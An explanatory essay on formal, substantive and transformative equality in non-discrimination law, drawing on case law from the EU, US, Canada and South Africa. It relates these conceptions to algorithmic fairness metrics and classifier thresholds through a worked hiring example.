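# Formal, substantive and transformative equality in non-discrimination law, and what each requires of algorithms

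## What do equality and fairness mean to lawyers and to engineers?

Non-discrimination law restricts how employers, landlords, schools and public bodies may use traits such as sex, ethnic origin or disability when they make decisions about people. Lawyers call these traits protected characteristics. They disagree about what it means to treat people equally, and commonly sort the answers into formal, substantive and transformative equality.

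Engineers came to the subject later, after software had begun to score job applicants and borrowers. Computer scientists noticed that a model can be accurate on average and still systematically disadvantage particular groups. The field of algorithmic fairness grew out of that observation, as Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Its basic tool is the fairness metric, a statistic that compares how a model treats groups or individuals. Lawyers and engineers now use many of the same terms, but not always with the same meanings. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that an engineer who wants to know which value of a metric would satisfy the law will mostly hear some version of "it depends".

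### Treating like cases alike

Lawyers and engineers both start from Aristotle's account of equality. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a just distribution as a proportion between people and shares, and says that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) writes the proportion as an equation: if two people have the relevant quality in amounts X and Y, their shares X′ and Y′ should satisfy X/Y = X′/Y′. For example, if the relevant quality is hours worked, someone who works twice the hours should get twice the pay.

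Aristotle recognized that the equation does not specify which quality to measure. He writes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but democrats take merit to mean free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence. He himself thought, for example, that the best flutes should go to the best players rather than the best-born, because good birth does not improve the playing.

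In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the American law professor Peter Westen argued that the rule that likes should be treated alike adds nothing to the standards used to apply it. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect, because no two people are, or alike in some respect, because any two people are and everybody would then have to be treated the same. It must mean alike in a respect that matters morally, and deciding which respect matters requires a standard from outside the idea of equality. But that standard already determines what each person should get. If the rule is that every qualified applicant gets an interview, then two qualified applicants each get one, and saying that they deserve equal treatment doesn't change the result. Westen concluded that lawyers should give up the rhetoric of equality.

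Burton (1982) replies to Westen in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* that legal rules are empty in the same sense as equality. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but its text does not settle whether a protester may hang the governor in effigy. A judge has to decide whether the effigy is more like a public speech against the governor or more like an actual hanging, which again means reasoning from likeness. Applying Westen's method would therefore mean rejecting legal argument altogether.

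Burton's reply is a good reason to keep the word "equality", but it does not fill the gap that Westen found. That gap is a practical problem for anyone who builds software, because a program can compare two applicants only on the features its designers chose. Somebody has to decide which similarities matter before the program can run.

Legislators make part of that decision when they list protected characteristics. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) argues that a bare principle of equal treatment has little content of its own, whereas non-discrimination starts from the premise that unequal treatment on suspect grounds is wrong. The list doesn't settle whether a decision-maker should ignore a protected characteristic or correct for its past effects on people's chances, and these two approaches can require opposite decisions.

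### Three conceptions of equality

Formal equality means treating like cases alike, so that a protected characteristic does not count in the decision. Loenen (2024) recalls in *From formal to (more) substantive equality approaches across jurisdictions*, a farewell lecture at Leiden University, that lawyers in the mid-1980s largely understood women's right to equality this way. Women were to have the same pay, protection against dismissal and social security benefits as men. Formal equality requires only the same treatment, whatever happens in practice, so an employer who gives a wheelchair user the same desk as everyone else satisfies it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *General comment no. 6* (2018), accepts that formal equality may help combat stereotypes and prejudice, but objects that it does not take account of differences between people.

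Substantive equality means judging treatment by its effects on groups that start from unequal positions, and adjusting for those positions. Loenen's example is part-time work. Many employers paid part-timers a lower hourly wage than full-timers, or kept them out of the pension scheme. This met the formal standard, because a man and a woman on the same part-time contract were treated the same. But most part-timers were women, because women did most of the caring at home, so the arrangement left women as a group worse off. Under a substantive standard, the employer has to justify that effect. The same standard supports a duty to supply the wheelchair user with a suitable desk. It also supports positive action, which Americans call affirmative action: measures that favour or support a disadvantaged group to offset its disadvantage. Matijević (2024), in *Navigating Through the Substantive Equality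 Doctrine*, describes the doctrine's goals as both redistribution and recognition, so it covers more than money and jobs.

Transformative equality means changing the institutions, norms and practices that produce group disadvantage. In the part-time case, this would mean changing the model of a male breadwinner and a female homemaker, around which law and society had organised working life. Loenen treats this kind of structural change as part of substantive equality, and the border between substantive and transformative equality is not sharp. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an employer can open its pension scheme to part-timers by changing its own rules, but no single employer can change who looks after the children.

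*The Concepts of Equality and Non-Discrimination in Europe* (McCrudden and Prechal, 2009), a report for the European Commission, instead distinguishes four meanings of equality in European law: rational consistency, the protection of valued public goods such as human rights, the prevention of harm to the status of particular groups, and a positive duty to promote equality in fact. Rational consistency is close to formal equality, and the positive duty goes well beyond it. The status-harm category includes bans on both direct and indirect discrimination, so the philosophical and legal categories do not correspond exactly.

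### Direct and indirect discrimination

Courts mostly work with narrower concepts than "equality". A police force that rejects every applicant shorter than 1.70 metres shows how they operate.

In EU and UK law, direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic. The claimant does not have to prove intent. A police force that refused to hire women would discriminate directly. So would an employer that rejected pregnant applicants, because EU judges regard pregnancy as inseparable from sex. The height rule is different because the force applies the same height requirement to men and women, and the result does not formally depend on sex.

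To show less favourable treatment, a claimant needs a comparator, a person in a comparable situation with a different protected characteristic. If no such person exists, EU law lets the claimant use a hypothetical one. The natural comparator for a woman of 1.65 metres is a man of the same height, whom the force also rejects. Westen's problem returns here as a procedural one, because choosing a comparator requires first deciding which similarities matter. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with workplace bans on religious dress. If a court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, the ban looks neutral because not every religious employee loses out. If it compares employees whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else, the ban falls entirely on one well-defined group.

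The height rule falls under indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A minimum of 1.70 metres excludes a large majority of women, and the Court of Justice of the EU treated such a rule as indirect discrimination in the *Kalliri* case. Weerts and colleagues link each ban to one half of Aristotle's formula. The ban on direct discrimination forbids treating likes differently, and the ban on indirect discrimination can forbid treating people the same when their positions differ.

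Objective justification is the defence that a rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A police force with a minimum height rule might argue that officers need physical strength. That is a legitimate aim, but height is a poor measure of strength, and a fitness test might select strong officers while excluding far fewer women. Where a less discriminatory alternative achieves the same aim, the employer must use it. EU courts weigh justifications case by case, so it is hard to predict whether one will succeed.

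Whether a case is classed as direct or indirect discrimination matters a great deal to the parties, because an employer can justify indirect discrimination on fairly open terms but can excuse direct discrimination only under a few exceptions written into the law. In both kinds of case, the claimant first presents enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a software equivalent of the height rule, a system that rejects application letters from a disproportionate number of people of one ethnicity. Such a system could breach the ban on indirect discrimination, although the paper also lists the lack of a clear-cut test among the ban's weaknesses.

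The US counterparts of direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment, which is intentional differential treatment, and disparate impact, which is the unjustified unequal effect of a neutral practice. Disparate impact predates indirect discrimination and goes back to *Griggs*, a 1971 case about an employer that required a high school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black Americans, who had much poorer educational opportunities, and the Supreme Court held that the employer had to show that the jobs needed it. Disparate treatment matches direct discrimination less closely, because it requires discriminatory intent. Direct discrimination in European law does not, so it covers more cases.

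*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) points out that technical papers tend to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable in a model. Ferrara, by contrast, defines equal treatment as the formal absence of disparate treatment, and counts a model as violating it if its logic depends on group membership even indirectly, through other features. A US lawyer might well analyse a model with only this indirect dependence under disparate impact, unless there was evidence of intent to discriminate.

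### How a classifier decides

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "invite" and "do not invite". The police height rule is a simple classifier with one feature (height) and one threshold (1.70 metres). A machine-learning classifier uses many features and learns from past records how much weight to give each.

In recruitment, the features might include years of experience, degrees and the words in a CV. Each past record also has a target label, the outcome the engineers want to predict, such as whether the person did well in the job. During training, the software adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new applicant x a score s(x), often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a positive label is. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold t,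 and the employer invites the applicants for whom s(x) ≥ t.

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is an applicant above the threshold whose label turns out negative, and a false negative is an applicant below it whose label would have been positive. The 1.65-metre applicant who would have made a good police officer is a false negative of the height rule. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The employer has to decide how many of each to accept, since the training data can't determine this.

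These errors are mismatches with the label, which may itself be wrong. Around 2017 Amazon was developing a CV-screening tool that penalised applicants for words associated with women, such as membership of a women's chess team. According to Amazon, nobody ever used it to hire. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the model learned from those records. Weerts and colleagues offer two explanations for why the company had hired fewer women, and both may be true. Past recruiters may have undervalued qualified women, in which case the records suffer from measurement bias, a systematic difference between what a model should predict and the recorded label it is trained on. Or fewer women with the right background may have applied because others had discouraged them from technical careers, in which case the records could be accurate and the injustice happened before hiring. Measurement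 bias conflicts with formal equality because sex indirectly affects the decision, while discouragement is a matter for substantive equality. An engineer cannot tell which explanation holds from the model's accuracy on the old records.

Engineers usually use "fairness" to mean something they can compute from scores, decisions and labels, such as whether two groups receive invitations or suffer errors at the same rate. Some also use lawyers' terms. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses "formal equality" for treating individuals consistently regardless of demographic identity, and distinguishes this from awareness of the group differences that matter in a given context. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) starts from Aristotle, as a law textbook might, and adds that a protected characteristic can change who counts as equal for a particular task. It also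 cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who associate formal equality with methods that try to mirror the world as it is, and substantive equality with methods that try to erode existing bias.

A fair-ml technique is a change to a model's data, training or outputs intended to satisfy a fairness metric or remove a source of bias. Before training, engineers can alter the data. They might correct suspect labels, give some records more weight, or collect more examples of a group that the records barely cover. During training they can change the goal. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the software minimises

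prediction error + λ × disparity,

where disparity is the gap on some fairness metric and λ sets how heavily that gap weighs against accuracy. After training they can leave the model alone and adjust its outputs, for example by setting a lower threshold for one group. A police force that kept its height rule but set separate minimums for men and women would be doing the same thing. Separate thresholds require the decision-maker to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, whereas changes to data or training often need that information only while engineers build the model.

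### A hiring example

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, which differ in a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. A classifier places each applicant in a high or low score band. Group A has 60 people in the high band and 40 in the low band, and group B has 30 and 70. According to the employer's records, 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band are qualified in both groups. The employer invites everyone in the high band to interview.

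| Group | Score band | Applicants | Qualified on record | Not qualified on record | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 60 | 48 | 12 | Yes |
| A | Low | 40 | 8 | 32 | No |
| B | High | 30 | 24 | 6 | Yes |
| B | Low | 70 | 14 | 56 | No |

Across all bands, 56 applicants in A and 38 in B are qualified. The groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the predicted outcome according to the data, are therefore 56% and 38%. The employer makes both kinds of error in each group. It invites 12 unqualified applicants from A and 6 from B, and it turns away 8 qualified applicants from A and 14 from B.

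A high score means the same thing in either group, and everyone faces the same cut-off. The employer invites 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Formal, substantive and transformative equality lead to different judgements of that result.

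## What is non-discrimination law for, and what does each aim require?

Whether anyone should object to inviting 60% of one group and 30% of another depends on what non-discrimination law is for. The philosopher Sophia Moreau set out a theory of wrongful discrimination in her book *Faces of Inequality*, and seven scholars wrote critical essays about it. All seven accept that discrimination sometimes wrongs people and that one purpose of the law is to put this right, as Moreau (2024) notes in *Equality, Subordination, and Methodology in Discrimination Theory*, but they agree on almost nothing else.

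Five aims recur in the literature: redistributing goods and opportunities, recognising groups that suffer stigma, protecting dignity and autonomy, accommodating different ways of life, and opening up institutions such as work, education and health care. These aims often support the same result, so they are easiest to tell apart in cases where they conflict.

### Redistributing goods and opportunities

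Poverty, unemployment and low pay fall disproportionately on women, ethnic minorities and disabled people. In *Substantive equality revisited* (2016), the Oxford law professor Sandra Fredman argues that the wrong lies in these consequences of belonging to a group, rather than in the fact that people differ. The resulting standard is asymmetric, in that it focuses on the group that is worse off, so it can rule out neutral practices. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who bases starting pay on applicants' previous salaries. Because women have earned less on average, this practice carries the old pay gap into the new job.

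It is harder to say how far redistribution should go. One answer is equality of results, under which each group gets its share of jobs or university places. But Fredman asks whether a workforce should mirror the population in age, religion, disability and sexual orientation as well as sex, and how an employer should weigh white women's representation against Black men's. Another answer is equality of opportunity. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished a procedural version, which removes obstacles such as word-of-mouth recruitment, from a substantive version, which gives people a real chance of meeting the criteria. The substantive version requires training and childcare, and may also require changing criteria such as unbroken employment, which disadvantages women who left work to raise children.

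Derek Parfit proposed giving priority to gains for the worse-off, whatever happens to the gap between them and others. Fredman thinks the gap still matters. A woman who earns more than the minimum wage but less than a man doing the same work still has a complaint.

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the link between indirect discrimination and distributive justice. He argues that a group's disadvantage in one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He adds that distributive justice concerns individuals, while indirect discrimination compares group averages. This second point has some force in the hiring example, because the 30 people invited from group B might be its richest members. His argument is less effective against a law that also has other purposes, such as reducing stigma.

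Redistribution can itself cause stigma. Free school meals in the UK help feed children from poorer families, but Fredman cites research in which 20% of entitled children did not take them. A third of the pupils surveyed, and more than two-fifths of the parents, mentioned embarrassment or fear of teasing.

### Recognising groups that suffer stigma

The recognition aim targets stigma, stereotyping, humiliation and violence, which people can suffer even when they are well off. It requires that no practice mark a group as inferior, so a court has to look at what a practice communicates as well as what it distributes. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racially separate schools were unequal even if their buildings and other facilities matched, because separation made Black children feel they had a lower status in the community.

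In a South African case, the aim of recognition conflicted with the aim of relief for a disadvantaged group. President Mandela pardoned imprisoned mothers of young children, and a father who was the sole carer of his own children challenged the pardon in *Hugo* (1997). The Constitutional Court rejected his claim. Justice Kriegler dissented because the pardon was based on the generalisation that women are the primary carers, which he thought restricted both sexes in forming their own identities. The pardon helped mothers but relied on a stereotype that has long limited their choices.

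### Protecting dignity and autonomy

Dignity overlaps with recognition, but it concerns each person as a human being rather than relations between groups. A decision-maker violates it by treating someone as having less worth, or by restricting her choices about her own life, because of a protected characteristic. Dignity requires equal concern and respect, which a decision-maker cannot show by treating everyone badly. It therefore rules out levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off and no one better off. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected a prison authority's argument that it segregated prisoners of all races equally.

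Respect for autonomy can conflict with redistribution. A woman may choose insecure, badly paid part-time work because it leaves her time to look after her children. If the law simply respects her choice, it leaves her poorer for a decision she made in a society that expects mothers to do the caring. Fredman would keep the option of part-time work but remove the penalties that come with it. She draws on Amartya Sen's theory of capabilities, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be, rather than what the rules formally permit.

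### Accommodating different ways of life

Employers and governments have designed working hours, public buildings and holidays around the needs of dominant groups, so everyone else has to conform or be disadvantaged. Under this aim, people should be able to remain different without that disadvantage, which usually means changing a rule or making an exception to it.

Which of those two remedies is better depends on the case. A Sikh builder who wears a turban needs an exemption from the hard-hat rule, and abolishing the rule for everyone would benefit nobody. Part-time work for mothers is a more doubtful exception, because it doesn't change the normal working week and leaves women in the worse jobs. The Canadian lawyers Gwen Brodsky and Shelagh Day object that accommodation lets people who think of themselves as normal go on designing institutions for themselves, as long as they make room for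 anyone who complains.

Accommodation also costs money. The American law professor Mark Kelman argues that an employer can end ordinary discrimination by changing its conduct, whereas accommodation uses limited resources that might do more good elsewhere. Fredman replies that the costs already exist. Without legal intervention, disabled people bear the costs of disability and women bear the costs of childcare, so the law only decides who should bear them. This reply is good where an adjustment shifts an existing burden, but weaker where the adjustment costs more than the burden it removes.

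Some groups' customs disadvantage their own members. In *Bhe* (2004), two young daughters inherited nothing from their father, who had died without a will, because a rule of African customary law passed his estate to a male relative. South Africa's constitution requires courts to accommodate customary law, but the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. Albertyn and Fredman (2015) argue in *Equality beyond dignity* that courts should not condemn customary law merely for differing from the common law, but that respect for difference cannot justify subjecting women to disadvantage and voicelessness.

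### Opening institutions

Exclusion from work, education, health care or politics is a wrong in itself, partly because people outside an institution have little influence over how it treats them. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in a 1938 footnote, suggesting that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" can block the political processes that would normally protect them. The Supreme Court of Canada later extended equality protection to non-citizens on similar grounds. Preventing exclusion requires that people have a real chance to enter an institution and take part in it on equal terms.

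Headcounts are an imperfect measure of participation. Women can reach senior posts by working the long hours that men with wives at home have traditionally worked, and by paying other women poorly to look after their children. They then have access to posts that still don't accommodate childcare. Fredman makes a similar point about American schools, where desegregation put Black and white pupils in the same building but often reproduced racial hierarchies inside it.

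### From Fraser and Honneth to Fredman's four dimensions

Much of this vocabulary comes from a debate between the critical theorists Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth in their book *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003). Honneth treated recognition as fundamental. He thought people need love, legal respect and esteem for what they contribute, and he saw disputes about money as disputes about esteem. In his view, care work pays badly because society puts a low value on work it associates with women.

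Fraser thought that neither kind of injustice reduced to the other. A Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop for him has plenty of money but suffers from misrecognition. A skilled white man who loses his factory job after a speculative merger suffers an economic injustice that changing attitudes towards white men would not fix. Fraser's goal was for people to be able to interact with others as peers, which she called parity of participation, and she thought either kind of injustice could prevent it. Ragnarsson's *Conceptions of Equality and the Distribution of Wealth in Human Rights Adjudication* explains that parity of participation does not require equal incomes but rules out gaps large enough to let some people dominate others.

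Fredman turned these ideas into a framework for lawyers. She describes substantive equality as having four dimensions:

- redressing disadvantage, including a lack of power or real choice as well as a lack of money
- countering stigma, stereotyping, prejudice, humiliation and violence
- enhancing voice and participation, both in politics and in the wider community
- accommodating difference and achieving structural change.

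Fredman does not list dignity separately. She prefers the concept of recognition because it treats identity as something people form through their relations with others, which makes harassment and stereotypes easier to address. She also leaves out choice because courts have sometimes rejected claims on the ground that the claimant could have chosen differently.

The dimensions are meant to correct each other. If disadvantage were all that mattered, the law would have no obvious reason to protect women or ethnic minorities rather than poor people in general. Fredman argues that equality law should apply when disadvantage coincides with stigma, exclusion or structural barriers, and that other rights, such as social security, should deal with poverty without these features. EU legislation draws a similar line. Its directives do not cover discrimination based on income or social background, as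 Weerts and colleagues point out. Ragnarsson sees a limitation in Fredman's account, which does not clearly treat economic inequality as a problem in itself, particularly inequality among the rich.

The structural dimension also applies to indirect discrimination. If an employer proves that a job needs a qualification that few women hold, the usual legal test would allow the requirement. Fredman would also ask for changes that help women to meet it, such as training, childcare or flexible hours.

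Fredman does not rank the four dimensions. She says that when they conflict, a court should look for a compromise that takes account of them all. This avoids automatically sacrificing one aim to another, but it leaves judges so much discretion that two of them could use the framework to reach opposite results in *Hugo*. She also says that accommodation can never extend to practices that compromise people's basic dignity and humanity, which looks very much like a ranking. She offers the framework for evaluating and redesigning laws rather than as a definition of equality, and it is more convincing in that role. In *Gender equality and human rights*, Fredman and Goldblatt find all four dimensions in the work of UN treaty bodies, though those bodies do not name them.

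### Is there one wrong or several?

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon replied to Fredman's article in the same issue of *I·CON* (volume 14, issue 3), which also printed a rejoinder by Fredman. MacKinnon holds that the core wrong is social hierarchy. In *Difference and Dominance*, an essay from the 1980s, she argued that the usual legal approach takes men as the standard, since women win equality by showing that they are the same as men, or special treatment by showing that they are different.

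MacKinnon (2020) writes in *Equality* that the opposite of equality is hierarchy rather than difference. Men differ from women as much as women differ from men, but only women rank lower as a result. A hierarchy in her sense must be systemic, cumulative and structural, and courts can look for concrete evidence of it. Her main example is sexual harassment. For a long time courts did not regard it as discrimination, because they attributed sexual behaviour to natural differences between the sexes. Once lawyers described it as a way of keeping women subordinate, it became an obvious case of inequality. On this view, a hierarchy operates through poverty, stigma and exclusion, so a list of them does not show what connects them.

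Fredman agrees that power matters, and she includes domination under disadvantage, citing both MacKinnon and the political theorist Iris Marion Young. But she favours several dimensions because, she argues, no single principle can cover everything substantive equality has to do. An employer also can't work out from the hierarchy alone whether to raise pay, stop harassment or change working hours. MacKinnon's account seems better for explaining why these harms fall on the same people, and Fredman's for deciding what to do about each of them.

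The American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives a different single answer in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as moral inferiors from a position of power or status. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it means in its social context, and neither the decision-maker's intentions nor the victim's feelings settle this. An employer who refuses to hire people whose surnames begin with A acts irrationally but does not demean them, because no history of contempt for such people gives the rule that meaning.

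Hellman has also questioned whether claimants always need a comparator. In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, she replies to the law professor Kenneth Simons, who thinks the wrong of discrimination always depends on how the state treated somebody else. She argues that US equal protection law contains both this comparative idea of the wrong and one that doesn't depend on any comparison. If she is right, a person whom the state has demeaned has a complaint even if it treated everyone else the same way.

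Her account fits segregation well, but it is harder to apply to a pension rule or a scoring formula that harms a group without expressing anything about it. Moreau (2020), in *Discrimination, Subordination, and Deliberative Freedom*, can deal with such cases because she recognises three wrongs. Discrimination can subordinate a group, deny people deliberative freedom (the freedom to make decisions about their lives without having to treat their sex or race as a burden), or deny them the basic goods they need to take part in society as equals. All three are failures to treat people as equals, but Moreau separates subordination from the denial of basic goods because they call for different remedies, and remedying one may leave the other in place.

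### Dignity as a legal test

In *Law v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada tried to use a single value, human dignity, as a legal test for discrimination. Nancy Law, a 30-year-old widow, was denied a survivor's pension because she was under 35 and had no dependent children or disability. The court held that a claimant had to show both unequal treatment on a protected ground and that the treatment offended her dignity, as seen by a reasonable person in her position. The judges considered whether her group was already disadvantaged, whether the rule matched the group's needs, whether the rule was meant to help people who were worse off, and how important the benefit was. Law lost because the court thought younger widows were better able to support themselves in the long run.

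The weakness of the test became clear in *Gosselin* (2002). Quebec paid welfare claimants under 30 about a third of the normal rate unless they joined a work or education programme, and the programmes had far too few places. Although Louise Gosselin and many others lived in real poverty, the majority rejected her claim, holding that the different rates did not show that the state valued one group's dignity above the other's. The British House of Lords reasoned in much the same way in *Reynolds* (2005), about lower benefits for people under 25. In both cases, the judges treated serious material harm as insufficient because they found no insult to dignity.

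The Canadian court dropped dignity as a separate requirement in *R. v. Kapp* (2008), a case about a fishing licence that gave three Indigenous communities exclusive access to a salmon fishery for 24 hours. Commercial fishers, most of them non-Indigenous, complained of racial discrimination. The court upheld the licence as part of a programme to help a disadvantaged group. The judges said that dignity remained a value behind the right to equality, but that as a legal test it was abstract and subjective, and had become "an additional burden on equality claimants". In *Withler* (2011), the court asked instead whether a measure perpetuated disadvantage or stereotyped the claimant's group.

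South African judges faced the same choice. In *Brink v Kitshoff* (1996), the Constitutional Court's first equality case, Justice O'Regan described the purpose of the right as remedying patterns of disadvantage. Later judgments made dignity the main concern, and disadvantage became one factor in deciding whether a measure had impaired it. Dignity had an obvious appeal because the apartheid state had degraded people for their race. But the legal scholars Cathi Albertyn and Beth Goldblatt objected in 1998 that focusing on dignity could turn systemic inequality into a question of individual self-worth.

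In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), the council had charged residents of two Black townships a flat rate for services and residents of mostly white old Pretoria according to consumption. It had also pursued unpaid bills more strictly in old Pretoria than in the townships. White residents complained, though they did not claim material harm. The majority accepted the different rates but held that the selective debt collection was unfair discrimination, because no racial group should be made to feel that the law would be used against it more harshly. Justice Sachs dissented, as he thought the majority should have given more weight to the complainants' position in the existing structure of advantage.

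Albertyn and Fredman largely side with Sachs, and argue that concern about stigma pushed disadvantage out of the analysis. But the majority had a point, because a council that enforces debts more strictly in white areas than in Black ones fairly plainly breaches formal equality. Many commentators also welcomed the judgment as an act of reconciliation. Dignity has also helped poor claimants. In *Khosa* (2004), the court struck down a rule that denied child benefits and old-age pensions to permanent residents who were not citizens, partly because it forced them to depend on family and friends and pushed them to the margins of society. Dignity can therefore cover material harm, but only if judges choose to interpret it that way, which they did not do in *Gosselin*.

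### Is transformation part of substantive equality?

Fredman, like Loenen, treats structural change as part of substantive equality, but others use the labels differently. The University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law* quotes the chair of the UN disability committee, who called all four of Fredman's dimensions components of a "transformative model of equality". Ragnarsson distinguishes formal, substantive and social equality, and by social equality he means ending relations of domination. He notes that some writers would count this as a kind of substantive equality.

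Substantive equality should arguably include transformation, because if courts only adjust outcomes, the law will have to correct the same disadvantage in every generation. Treating transformation as a separate ideal could also give judges an excuse to leave it to politicians.

Separating substantive from transformative equality is useful in practice because an employer or a court can often do one without the other, as in the example of part-timers' pensions. Fraser distinguished affirmative remedies, which correct unfair outcomes, from transformative remedies, which change the arrangements that produce them. Albertyn (2007), in *Substantive equality and transformation in South Africa*, similarly distinguishes "inclusionary" from "transformatory" effects of equality judgments. She thinks substantive equality can in principle support transformation, but that the limits of courts as institutions,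 and how far judges are willing to recognise systemic inequality, restrict what it achieves in practice. Her findings suggest that the separate label is worth keeping even if the two ideas belong together in theory, because without it a judgment that admits a few more people to an unchanged institution can be mistaken for structural reform.

In the hiring example, the employer could invite more people from group B without changing anything about the job. Each aim therefore requires a different assessment of the model. Counts of invitations and qualifications provide a good deal of evidence about redistribution, but little about whether the job suits people with caring duties, and none about whether applicants had any say in the selection criteria.

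| Aim | Standard of equal treatment | Question for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Reduce the disadvantage of groups that start worse off | Who gains and who loses from its decisions, and do they deepen existing disadvantage? |
| Recognition | Do not mark any group as inferior | Do its categories, labels or outputs repeat a stereotype? |
| Dignity and autonomy | Show each person equal concern and respect | Does it reduce a person to a generalisation about her group, or penalise her for choices about her own life? |
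| Accommodation | Let people keep their differences without penalty | Does it mark people down for a career, body or way of life that is unusual in its training data? |
| Access and participation | Give people a real chance to enter institutions and influence them | Whom does it keep out, and did those people have a say in its design? |

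## Which conception of equality do courts and governments enforce?

Few statutes name the conception of equality behind them. A better guide is whether courts allow claims by people who were treated the same as everyone else but ended up worse off because of a protected characteristic. Courts in the EU, Canada, South Africa and India allow such claims, though on different terms. American courts do too, but the federal government has been withdrawing its support for them since April 2025.

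### The European Union

Sandra Wachter and her colleagues hold that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, and the legislation offers considerable support for this view. It bans indirect discrimination, requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, and lets member states adopt positive action to achieve "full equality in practice". The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 2026, goes further. If a larger employer finds a gap of at least 5% between men's and women's average pay for equivalent work, and neither justifies nor closes it, the employer must review its pay structure with workers' representatives, even if no individual has complained.

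The Court of Justice has sometimes taken a similar approach. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to stop tampering, while customers elsewhere could read theirs at eye level. The Court held that this practice could be direct discrimination, that its stigmatising character mattered, and that a shopkeeper in the district could complain even though she was not Roma.

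Other judgments are much narrower. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer with Danish citizenship for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. It also rejected indirect discrimination, because the rule burdened everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries rather than one ethnic group. A lender whose model gives lower scores to foreign-born applicants could raise the same defence, even if most of those applicants belong to ethnic minorities.

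*Parris* (2016) concerned a lecturer in Dublin whose pension scheme would pay his surviving partner only if the couple had married or registered a civil partnership before he turned 60. Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, when he was 64, so he could never have met the condition. The Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds together could not amount to discrimination if neither did separately. Under substantive equality, the Court would have started from the fact that the law had shut gay people of his generation out of the benefit.

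EU law also permits positive action but does not generally require it, and the Court has tended to treat it as an exception to equal treatment. Wachter and her colleagues are therefore right about the purpose of much of the legislation, but less accurate about what claimants can obtain. In practice the Court enforces formal equality and a test of unequal effects, though it applies that test inconsistently.

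### Canada, South Africa and India

After the Supreme Court of Canada gave up dignity as a separate requirement, it built its test around disadvantage. *Fraser v Canada* (2020) concerned three women retired from the national police force. While their children were young, they had shared jobs instead of working full time. Officers who took unpaid leave could later buy back the pension rights they had missed, but job-sharers could not. The rule applied equally to men and women, but nearly all job-sharers were women, usually with children to look after.

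Justice Abella, writing for a six-to-three majority, asked whether the rule distinguished between people on a protected ground, on its face or in its effects, and whether it reinforced, perpetuated or worsened their disadvantage. She answered yes to both. The government argued that the women had chosen to share jobs, but Abella replied that unequal responsibility for childcare shapes such choices.

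Two years later the court made these claims harder to prove. Cheyenne Sharma, a 20-year-old Ojibwe woman who was facing eviction, had brought nearly two kilograms of cocaine into Canada. She wanted to serve her sentence in the community, but in 2012 Parliament had removed that option for a range of serious offences. Indigenous people are heavily overrepresented in Canadian prisons, and Sharma argued that removing an alternative to prison would make this worse.

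In *R v Sharma* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Sharma's equality claim by five votes to four. Justices Brown and Rowe, who had dissented in *Fraser*, wrote for the majority that she had to prove that the new sentencing rule itself created or contributed to a disproportionate effect on Indigenous offenders, and that evidence of their existing overrepresentation in prison was not enough. The majority added that the state has no general duty to remedy social inequality. *Fraser* remains the law, but a claimant now has to separate the effect of a rule from the inequality that preceded it, which is difficult when the decision-maker holds most of the data.

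South Africa's constitution makes correcting past disadvantage part of the right to equality. After the first democratic election in 1994, the state paid larger pension contributions for new members of parliament than for those who had already built up pensions under apartheid. Frederik van Heerden, a member of the older group, complained of discrimination. In *Minister of Finance v Van Heerden* (2004), Justice Moseneke held that such measures are part of equality rather than an exception that the state must justify. A measure qualifies if it targets people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged, aims to protect or advance them, and promotes equality. Some of the new members had never suffered discrimination, but the court did not require that every beneficiary had.

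The same court has also accepted the kind of argument that failed in *Parris*. In *Mahlangu* (2020), the majority looked at race, sex and gender together and struck down a law's exclusion of domestic workers, most of them Black women, from compensation for injuries at work. Of the four jurisdictions, South Africa comes closest to transformative equality, although Albertyn's doubts about what courts can achieve still apply.

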